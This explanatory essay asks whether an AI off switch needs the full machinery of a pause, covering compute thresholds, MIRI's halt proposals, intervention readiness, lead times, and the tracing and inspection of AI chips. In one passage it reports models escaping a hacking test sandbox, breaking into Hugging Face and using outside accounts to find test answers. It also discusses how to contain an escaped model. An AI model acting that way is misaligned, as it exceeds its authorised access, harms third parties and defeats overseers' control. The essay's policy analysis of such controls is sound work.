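# Does an AI off switch need the full machinery of a pause?

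## What an AI off switch is, and why its cost is disputed

An AI off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development on demand, whether or not anyone ever uses it. The debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces them. Some people who fear a catastrophe from such models want the world to stop developing them. Governments have not agreed to stop, so some who favor stopping propose building an off switch first and deciding later whether to use it, which they expect to be easier to agree on. Critics object that an off switch that worked would include nearly everything a pause does, so the political fight would still come at the start.

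### Why a switch would act on computing power

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, a developer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process for weeks or months. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, called FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of text therefore quadruples the arithmetic.

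Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a company with millions of users may still need a great many chips for inference. The same chips can be used for training or inference, which matters to anyone checking from outside what a data center is doing.

The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for these calculations. Analysts usually measure them against Nvidia's H100, converting faster or slower chips into "H100-equivalents" so they can be counted together. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. A cluster of that size fills a large building, draws tens of megawatts and leaves a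 record of purchase orders.

That is why most plans for stopping AI development start with the hardware. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give four reasons why computing power, or "compute", is convenient to control: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated. The other ingredients of a frontier model are much harder to control, because a training method can be emailed and a researcher can change employers or countries. A law or treaty can set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation or a cluster size, and apply its rules only above that threshold.

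Barnett and Scher expect that controlling AI through its chips will eventually become harder. Better algorithms could reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, developers could hide their chips or spread them over many sites, and more countries could learn to make their own chips.

### Three things called a kill switch

The press mostly writes about a "kill switch", and the phrase covers at least three acts of very different size.

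The smallest off switch shuts down one deployed model, or one copy of it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) takes the idea from industrial safety, where emergency systems stop a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. It describes AI versions at every level from the hardware to the network, where an operator might block a single internet address or disconnect an entire data center. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has built a commercial version called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep this kind of shutdown ability. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill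 switch?* that a local shutdown is "probably technically trivial", since an operator can unplug a cable.

Switching off an AI model is trivial as long as it runs on known servers whose owner wants it off. Feldgoise and colleagues think that stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broader interventions at once, and more coordination among the people who control them. Governments can also cause a shutdown, sometimes indirectly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order applied to the use of two finished models and did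 not stop anyone from training new ones.

Stopping one country's developers is a larger step because it also affects models that do not exist yet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for this in the United States, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. The standard objection is that other countries would carry on. When the UK government turned down calls for a kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) covered the decision under a headline that makes this point about systems built in the US, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. But Barnett and Scher think that a US-only pause might be enough for a while if American developers were far enough ahead, and that the time could be used to negotiate with other countries.

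Fortune (2024) also used the term "kill switch" for a pledge by AI companies to halt development of their own most advanced models if risks passed certain thresholds. The pledge, made at a summit in South Korea, was not legally binding and did not define the thresholds.

Halting frontier development worldwide is a different problem from unplugging a cable. The people who must stop may not want to, some may work at sites unknown to outsiders, and the halt may have to last for years. Vermeer called even the narrower job of cutting off running systems worldwide "almost impossible". One family of proposals would build the control into the chips. Axios cites a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a chip that works only with a valid license. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that stops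 working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Such features, which engineers call hardware-enabled mechanisms, would restrict only the chips that have them.

### Build it now, decide later

The fullest case for a worldwide off switch comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that began shifting its focus from technical work toward policy in 2023. A May 2025 agenda by Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, defines the two central terms. The Off Switch is the equipment, laws and institutions that the world would need to shut down any AI project, anywhere, that had become dangerous enough. The Halt is a coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment that lasts until development can be made safe, possibly decades. In lowercase, a halt is any stop to specified AI activities,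 however long. A pause regime is the rules, monitoring, verification and enforcement that keep a halt in force.

Barnett and Scher leave open who would hold the switch, but they mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. They also picture several settings, which would halt different activities for different lengths of time, so that the response could differ between terrorists misusing a model and a model that has escaped. A halt would have up to three stages. The first, acute risk mitigation, deals with an emergency already under way and is unnecessary if the world halts before one happens. The second is a short-term pause of months to years, which gives time to prepare the machinery for a longer halt, since that will not be ready at once. The third is a long-term moratorium.

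The political case for an off switch separates building the capacity to halt AI from using it. Barnett and Scher accept that consensus for a halt does not exist, but argue that it "should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop" in a coordinated way if it so decides. Governments could build the capacity without committing to use it at once or agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so people who doubt that AI could escape human control would also have reasons to want it. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 recommends starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible, and starting soon because the infrastructure could take years to build.

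There is some tension inside the proposal. MIRI openly wants the halt, and Barnett and Scher call it the most credible path to avoiding human extinction, so a government that distrusts that goal has reason to distrust the first step towards it. They also write that winning over key decision makers is the most difficult hurdle in building the switch, which suggests that the switch is controversial. Perhaps decision makers would accept the principle more easily than the inspections. The design is also unfinished. Barnett and Scher list several important open questions, including what the smallest useful version would be (a switch for the US alone, for example), whether a president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do it, and which components must exist well in advance and which could follow at short notice. The dispute over cost depends heavily on the answer to that last question.

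These questions became practical in 2026. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of hacking skill. Looking for the test's answers, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' usual refusals for the test. The company could have stopped the test at the first warning. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After that summer's incidents, half of US adults told pollsters that AI development should pause, according to a figure cited in Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should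 Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. Critics answered the same day that China would use the time to catch up, Berkowitz reported. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance among the other obstacles.

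### The objection in four steps

The case against expecting a cheap switch runs as follows.

1. An off switch is credible only if it would work when someone used it.
2. For it to work, governments must have agreed beforehand on monitoring, verification, legal authority and enforcement.
3. Those are the things that make a pause politically costly.
4. So building the switch does not avoid the cost.

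Verification here means checking, without relying on trust, that another party is following a rule. MIRI's own account of an enforceable pause lends some support to step 2. MIRI says international agreements would have to specify what is permitted, set up ways to verify compliance, and settle what happens after a violation. Its suggested methods include closely monitoring AI chips, limiting the publication of algorithmic improvements, and steering key researchers toward safer work.

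Premise 1 is about credibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this issue in September 2026 when he suggested that lawmakers may need to decide whether every AI lab must have a kill switch that outsiders can check (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). It is harder to establish that a worldwide halt "would work" than that shutting down one company's servers would. A worldwide halt depends on how long a limit on computing power stays effective as algorithms improve, and on whether other countries would also stop and could show that they had.

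Premise 2 combines several claims that can fail separately. It matters whether a government can find AI chips that have already been shipped, and whether an inspector can tell what a chip is computing without seeing a company's secrets. Existing AI laws may already require some of the reporting. A government may lack the legal power to order a stop, and company promises might cover some of what the premise assigns to states. The premise also says "beforehand", and whether that is necessary has to be tested for each part of the switch. If a part takes a month to set up, and a developer who ignores the halt would need a year to finish a dangerous system, that part can wait until somebody decides to stop. The extreme case is a halt ordered with very little preparation.

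Premise 3 concerns politics. Testing it means working out what permanent monitoring would cost firms and users, and separating the costs of the machinery from the costs of stopping. Inspectors in data centers are a cost of the machinery, which companies would bear even if nobody ever ordered a halt. Lost revenue from models that no one may train is a cost of stopping. Step 4 follows in full only if the first three premises hold and the political cost comes entirely from the machinery. If part of that cost comes from stopping, a switch that nobody has yet used would avoid that part, and the dispute would then be about how large it is.

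## Listing the parts and testing which can wait

Premise 2 of the objection is that the machinery of a halt must exist before anyone decides to halt. Testing this premise requires a list of the machinery and a way to tell which parts can wait.

### The parts list

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 technical interventions that could help governments bring about a coordinated halt. They sort the interventions into six groups and grade the technology behind each one. High readiness means that no technological hurdle remains. Medium readiness means that real-world use would still take significant effort. Low readiness means that not even a working prototype exists and that important aspects still lack a definition. The grades break down by group as follows:

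| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories, controlling the equipment they need | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute monitoring | Setting compute thresholds, restricting what chips may run | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-compute monitoring | Testing models, protecting whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
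| Limiting proliferation | Securing trained models against theft, limiting their open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Tracking key researchers, banning some lines of work | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All groups | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

So 15 of the 35 face no technological obstacle, but the grades cover only technology. Espionage gets a high grade, and so does tracking where leading researchers are and whom they work for. Either could be harder to get through a legislature than a chip feature that nobody has designed yet.

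Barnett and colleagues also rate how far five governance plans depend on each intervention. "Required" means the plan cannot do without it. "Helpful" means it serves some function of the plan but is not essential. "Maybe required" means either that several methods could do the same job or that it is unclear whether the job will need doing at all. Two of the plans are MIRI's own, one for a halt after a late disaster and one for a stop to chip production. Of the other three, *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* would enforce limits on computation through the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilizing AI projects.

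Barnett and colleagues conclude that all five plans need substantial control over AI computing power, through chip tracking, data center monitoring or manufacturing restrictions. Most of the plans also need models to be secured and their open release restricted, and most rely on at least one part with a low readiness grade. Barnett and colleagues call their ratings preliminary.

The "or" in that conclusion means that some of the 35 interventions are alternatives, so a critic who adds up all of them overstates the burden of building a switch. The list also includes *Superintelligence Strategy*. A government could follow that plan without ever agreeing to a pause, and it would still want to control where the chips go. At least part of the machinery therefore appeals to people who do not want a pause, as MIRI has argued.

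A government cannot install something that has no prototype, so the low grades look worse for the switch, but nearly all of the eight interventions that received them have a cruder substitute elsewhere on the list. Three of the eight concern features built into chips: locating a chip, monitoring or restricting its use, and checking that new chips have the specified features. The rest are software monitoring, control of consumer computers, automated auditors, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that resist retraining for dangerous uses. As substitutes, inspectors can count chips in a building, an operator can restrict a whole data center, and human auditors can work inside a company.

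A government that used the substitutes would mostly lose precision. Barnett and colleagues write that a monitoring regime might shut chips off completely or permit some workloads that inspectors can verify, depending on how far verification has progressed. With crude tools, a government could still stop a dangerous training run, but it would also stop much harmless work, which would make the halt more expensive. Consumer hardware is the exception, because nothing else on the list would work as a substitute if better algorithms made dangerous work possible on gaming computers.

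One of the low grades may already be out of date. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia's H100.

### The switch beside the "pause button"

The objection is that a list of parts for a pause would look much the same. This can be checked against the ten mechanisms listed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) for a "Compute Pause Button", a proposed worldwide system that would prevent training runs above a compute threshold.

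Four of the ten are technical: FLOP caps enforced by hardware, licenses that chips can check offline, fixed configurations of chips, and model locking, which restricts how a model can be deployed. Four concern tracing: monitoring key materials, a global registry of computing power, a documented chain of custody for chips, and "know your customer" checks on buyers. The last two, export controls and limits on chip production, are regulatory.

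Nine of the ten mechanisms have a close counterpart among MIRI's 35. For example, a registry and a chain of custody serve the same purpose as MIRI's shipment tracking, and the caps and licenses fall under its hardware-enabled mechanisms. The tenth, customer checks, is missing from the 35, but MIRI includes it in a separate list for emergencies. This overlap is weaker evidence of what a halt requires than it would be if the two teams had worked independently, because Al Ramiah and colleagues took their mechanisms mainly from an earlier MIRI study.

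MIRI's list for the capacity to halt is longer than the list for a pause, which doesn't support the idea that an off switch needs less machinery than a pause. The pause button is aimed at training. MIRI's list also covers inference and post-training (the further adjustment of a model after its main training run), so it adds whistleblowers, security against theft and oversight of research.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also make a claim close to premise 2. They compare technical controls, tracing and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if any leg is missing. They argue that policymakers could press the button with confidence only once each mechanism has rules, enforcement and verification. They illustrate this sequence with taxes, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages before workers can spend it, and auditors later look for evasion.

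The tax comparison also gives a possible reply to the objection. A government could have payroll records, trained auditors and a tax code but set the rate at zero. Firms would have to pay for filing returns but would owe no tax. An unused off switch is in roughly the same position. Both lists mix machinery of this kind with orders that a government would give only when halting AI development. A chip registry has to exist before anyone can consult it. Shutting down a chip factory or banning a line of research is part of the halt, and until then the government needs only the legal power to do it and perhaps a draft order.

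The overlap shows that a switch and a pause need the same kinds of things, but not that they need them at the same time. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the infrastructure must exist before governments need it, and they give hardware-enabled mechanisms as an example, but they do not estimate how long any of the 35 would take to build.

### How the list shrinks with scope

Most of the list is needed because the halt is meant to be worldwide. A developer shutting off a single model on its own servers needs little of it, just a plan and access to the power supply or the network. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work, because they have to decide in advance how they will respond.

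The list for one model grows quickly if the model escapes. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say authorities would have to trace the model to physical hardware, perhaps through its internet address, and try to stop it from spreading with identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online labor platforms. Then they would shut the hardware down. Shutting down the hardware is fairly straightforward if the model is confined to data centers. If it has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether a shutdown would be possible at all. The ideas they suggest for research include cutting parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse.

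Stopping all the developers in one country is a bigger job than unplugging one model, but the government has courts and police, can demand reports, and can send inspectors to data centers without asking another state. Shipment tracking, inspections, compute thresholds, mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection all have high readiness grades. At least at first, the government does not need to watch for new chip factories abroad, because it is stopping only the use of chips on its own territory. It also does not yet need to prove to rivals that it has stopped, unless it wants something from them in return. It would still need to secure its developers' models, since a foreign laboratory that stole one could continue developing it.

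A global off switch needs every part on the list, and it also needs consent, which no technology can supply. Michael Vermeer of RAND, who considers a local cutoff trivial and a global one almost impossible, told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. But Vermeer was talking about running systems, and a worldwide stop to training new ones may be easier in one respect. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it would be simple to stop producing new AI chips, because the supply chain is so concentrated that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate it. Monitoring the chips that already exist is harder.

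A government that wants to limit what a switch requires could therefore start with a narrow one. Critics object that a narrow switch does not stop the rest of the world, and they are right when developers in any country could create the danger. A national switch could still serve as a first stage if the country using it were far enough ahead to negotiate in the meantime.

### Four conditions for waiting

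A part of the switch can wait until the decision to halt if it meets four conditions:

1. Its lead time is shorter than the time available. Lead time runs from deciding to build the part to having it work. The time available runs from the decision to halt until a developer who does not comply could finish the dangerous system.
2. What the part relies on does not decay in the meantime.
3. Other parties whose consent it needs will still be willing to give it.
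4. Its absence does not make the threat to halt empty.

A part that fails any of the four has to exist beforehand, or at least be under construction.

Lead times vary widely. A government could write down a compute threshold in days, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware. If only months are available, that kind of verification fails the first condition.

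The effect of delay is easiest to see with chips. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because delay will only make it more difficult. They cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. On that forecast, a registry that recorded only new sales from the first day would cover at least 90 percent of the computing power in place at the end of the two years. A registry begun then would have to trace all of it back through resellers and subsidiaries. Delay is a bigger problem with open release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. MIRI highlights a 2026 paper by its own researchers on how states might lose the option to govern AI by delaying.

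Other parts become outdated if governments build them too early. A compute threshold fixed today would lose its meaning as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the number, and note that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its thresholds without full approval from Parliament. Governments can therefore wait to choose the number, as long as someone already has the authority to set it.

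Waiting could make consent harder or easier to get. If more countries learn to make AI chips, more governments will have to agree. A country might also refuse later what it would accept now, for instance because it has taken the lead. But a disaster could make agreement easier. MIRI describes a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to produce broad support for a pause, but cautions that there may be no such accident before a much worse one. Waiting for agreement to become easier therefore risks the worse accident happening first.

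### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip registry takes 12 months to set up, legislation takes 6 and an international agreement takes 18. Suppose also that a developer who ignored the halt could finish the dangerous system 9 months after the decision. If work on all three parts begins on the day of the decision, the switch won't be complete until the international agreement is finished in month 18, which is 9 months too late.

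| Part | Lead time | Delay past the deadline if work starts at the decision | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 6 months | None | 3 months after the decision |
| Chip registry | 12 months | 3 months | 3 months before the decision |
| Agreement | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months before the decision |

Only the legislation seems able to wait, but that changes if the parts depend on each other, as they may in practice. If officials need a law to make companies register their chips, the registry cannot start until the legislation is finished. The legislation takes 6 months and the registry 12, so together they take 18 months, as long as the agreement. To meet the deadline, the legislature would have to start 9 months before the decision to halt, even though legislation alone takes only 6 months. How early work must start depends on the total lead time of the longest chain of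 dependent steps.

The time available can also grow. Suppose the government already has a standby authority, a legal power enacted in advance and used only when a stated condition is met. On the day of the decision, it orders the largest known data centers to stop training. If that sets the defiant developer back by 9 months, the time available doubles to 18. The registry no longer has to wait for a law and is ready in month 12, and the agreement is ready in month 18, just in time. Enacting the authority beforehand has allowed the two slowest parts, the registry and the agreement, to wait. MIRI's three-stage halt relies on the same effect, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also builds up its draft agreement in stages.

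Real planners would not know any of these numbers with much confidence. If the time available turned out to be 4 months, even the legislation would be late. Finishing a registry a month late could also be worse than finishing it a year early, because a late registry may be useless, while an early one only wastes some money. Both points are reasons to start earlier than a best guess would suggest.

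### Credible before it is complete

The fourth condition is about threats. A switch can help without being used if developers and governments behave more carefully because they know it exists. Nuclear history suggests that even an unfinished switch could have this effect.

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not. Japan is the usual example. It has the engineers, the facilities and a stock of separated plutonium, and other governments take that into account even though it has no bomb. Analysts often measure a latent state's position by its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. Breakout time was central to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium to stretch the estimate from two or three months to about a year. The aim was to let other governments notice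 a violation and respond before Iran had the material. Breakout time corresponds to the time available in the first condition of the test.

Latency also matters for the switch itself, because others respond to how soon the capacity could be complete. A government three months away from a working chip registry can make a more believable threat than one three years away, though neither has a registry today.

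The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a force can be a credible deterrent even if it could never defeat an attack. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin was far too small to hold off a Soviet attack, but it deterred one because an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out. A standby authority that takes effect automatically at a stated threshold could similarly make it harder to back down from an AI halt, even with much of the enforcement machinery unfinished.

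An off switch would probably lack commitment more than anything else. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and hurts its owner's competitive position. Building more of the equipment would not change those incentives. Schelling also argued that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will avert the punishment, since people otherwise have no reason to comply. This is a problem for the switch, because a developer who believes the government intends to halt everything anyway gains nothing by staying below the threshold, and MIRI, the switch's main advocate, wants such a halt.

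The nuclear comparison is limited because a latent nuclear state would finish its weapon in its own facilities, whereas a government finishing a worldwide switch needs other governments to open theirs. Deterrence also depends on which parts are missing. Developers might still fear a switch with no settled schedule of fines, because they would expect a government to improvise penalties. They have much less to fear if they know the government cannot find their chips. The fourth condition is therefore hardest to meet for the parts that detect violations.

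Even an incomplete switch may be worth having. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that kill switches in chips and protocols for shutting down data centers would not solve the problem alone, partly because there may be no warning. It still recommends them because they are relatively cheap and could help in marginal cases. Since this comes from advocates of a worldwide halt, the concession that these measures are not enough is more persuasive than the claim that they are cheap.

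A part that can wait may still be worth preparing early. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives criteria for choosing these early measures in case AI research becomes heavily automated. A measure should target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if the risks never materialize. It should not put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a compatible proposal that governments first specify the dangerous activities and their thresholds, then slow development only if someone exceeds those thresholds.

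A part that cannot wait but meets these criteria is easy to defend, and governments could build it while still disagreeing about a pause. The objection is strongest against parts that cannot wait and don't meet the criteria, such as a permanent inspectorate with access to every large data center. The number of such parts depends on what each job involves, starting with finding the chips.

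## Finding the chips that have already been sold

A government that orders a halt has to know where the AI chips are. Companies will have been buying, moving and reselling them for years by then, and there is no international register of where they went. Officials would have to trace them through invoices, customs forms and electricity use. They could probably find most of the chips this way, but a violator would not need many to break the halt.

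### How many chips there are, and how few would matter

The research group Epoch AI uses company accounts, customs data and satellite images to estimate the world's AI computing power. It estimates that 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies a stock of about 31 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that has continued, the stock is now approaching 50 million, but the 31 million figure is firmer.

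Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI calculates. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or what they rent abroad. A separate estimate based on customs records is that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

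An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a hundred thousand of them reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a thousand reach 10^24 in the same time. The last row of the table uses 660,000 H100-equivalents, the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) for how much smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

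| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of 31 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 660,000 | 2.1% | 1 hour | 4.4 days |

The times assume that all the missing chips work together in one cluster, which is unlikely for smuggled chips that brokers sell a few hundred at a time. Still, an inspectorate could account for 99.7 percent of the world's AI computing power and miss enough for a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP. When the stock was 20 million chips, the same 100,000 were 0.5 percent of it. As the stock grows, the percentage that inspectors can safely miss shrinks, because a violator still needs the same number of chips.

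Outside estimates are far too coarse to reveal missing chips. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so the total is uncertain by millions of chips. Officials would need records of individual chips by serial number to notice that 100,000 had gone missing.

### The makers' books and the owners' declarations

The count would start with the manufacturers, because there are few of them. Five companies design most AI chips, and nearly all the chips except Huawei's pass through one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in them. Epoch AI has to estimate Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and estimated prices, but a government with legal powers could ask for the exact numbers and check them against TSMC's output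 and the memory makers' deliveries. A designer that wanted to hide 100,000 chips would need its suppliers to falsify their records too.

The first sale is therefore easy to establish, but later transfers are harder to trace. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was redirecting the servers to China. A sales ledger would record the pass-through company as the buyer but not show where the servers went next. Customs data helps only a little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The Financial Times had reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in a few months of 2025, so the shipments C4ADS could identify were a very small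 part of the trade. C4ADS thinks its total is almost certainly too low, since it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

TSMC's current books don't include chips made in China. Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes for the sake of argument that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimate. Even then, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. That is reassuring about the balance between the two countries, but much less so about the accuracy of a chip count. Nvidia's output in 2025 was about 9 million H100-equivalents, so 5 percent is about 450,000, and halving the assumed Huawei output lowers the total by more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty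 about this one company's output is therefore twice the size of the hidden cluster in the example. Better access to memory would not make Huawei a major source of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if the company smuggled in ten times its usable domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Next, the government would ask the owners what they have. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report large clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the five largest owners have kept their share, their declarations would cover about 22 million of the 31 million H100-equivalents. Owners have good reason to keep accurate lists, because they insure the chips and depreciate them for tax. Whoever physically holds a chip would have to declare it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and officials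 might otherwise count the same chip twice. Officials would also have to ask about chips in warehouses, because Epoch's sales figures include chips that buyers have received but not yet put into operation.

The remaining 9 million or so belong to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms, universities and governments, and some of these owners would not declare a military cluster. Any declaration rule also needs a minimum size. If it exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a hundred exempt sites could legally hold almost 100,000 undeclared chips. Owners could also claim that missing chips were scrapped. AI chips probably last three to six years, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals. If owners reported 3 percent of the present stock as scrapped, that would be 930,000 H100-equivalents, and without proof of destruction nobody could tell whether they had been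 destroyed or sold.

### What power lines and satellites show

Very large sites are hard to hide. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues in its online supplement that governments could probably locate the large data centers in any country from their size, heat and transmission lines. A site inside a mountain could generate its own electricity, but by the supplement's calculation, powering 10,000 advanced chips would take about a tank truck of diesel every day. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need ten trucks a day.

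Public tracking shows roughly how much AI computing power can be found without legal powers. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's total at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one facility Epoch tracks, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. So analysts using commercial images can estimate the capacity of a Chinese site close to the size in the 29-day example, but they usually know where to look. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and satellite imagery, and an owner who wanted to hide a site would at least avoid the announcements. A national intelligence agency should do better than 44 percent, but it is hard to say by how much.

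Newer chips are also harder to detect because they use less electricity for the same amount of computing. Horinger uses about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, partly because Huawei's chips are inefficient. A recent Nvidia chip draws around 1,000 watts and does the work of more than two H100s. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents might contain 45,000 of these chips and draw about 90 megawatts, half of it for cooling and other equipment, which is still conspicuous. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 9 megawatts, and one of 1,000 would draw less than 1 megawatt, like many ordinary factories. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the electricity needed for a given amount of computing halves in under three years. An undeclared site of 10,000 H100-equivalents looks like the most worrying case, because it would finish 10^26 FLOP in less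 than ten months without needing as much electricity as a small city.

### Inspecting, then adding up

Inspectors could test a random sample of the chips at a declared site instead of examining every one. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing or fake. An inspector who tests 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip, because the chance that all 300 are good is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If only 100 are bad, the inspector has to test about 3,000 for the same chance. Where possible, the inspector should verify each sampled chip's identity electronically, since somebody can move a label from one server to another.

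Inspectors can also talk to people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives an optimistic account in which inspectors work alongside laboratory and data center staff and question them, much as they do at nuclear plants and banks, making an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as an airplane leaving a runway. This seems right for sites that inspectors already visit. It does not help them find a building they have never heard of, although a technician who once worked there might. Barnett and colleagues list another measure that would simplify the search, moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers. Any large group of chips found elsewhere would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what it was for. They give the measure only a medium readiness grade.

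Finally, officials would check that, for each chip model, the number manufactured equals the total in use, in storage, in transit and verifiably destroyed. Any remaining chips are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, where some loss is normal because material sticks to pipes and measurements are imprecise. Chips are easier to account for because they are whole objects with serial numbers, so in principle the remainder should be zero.

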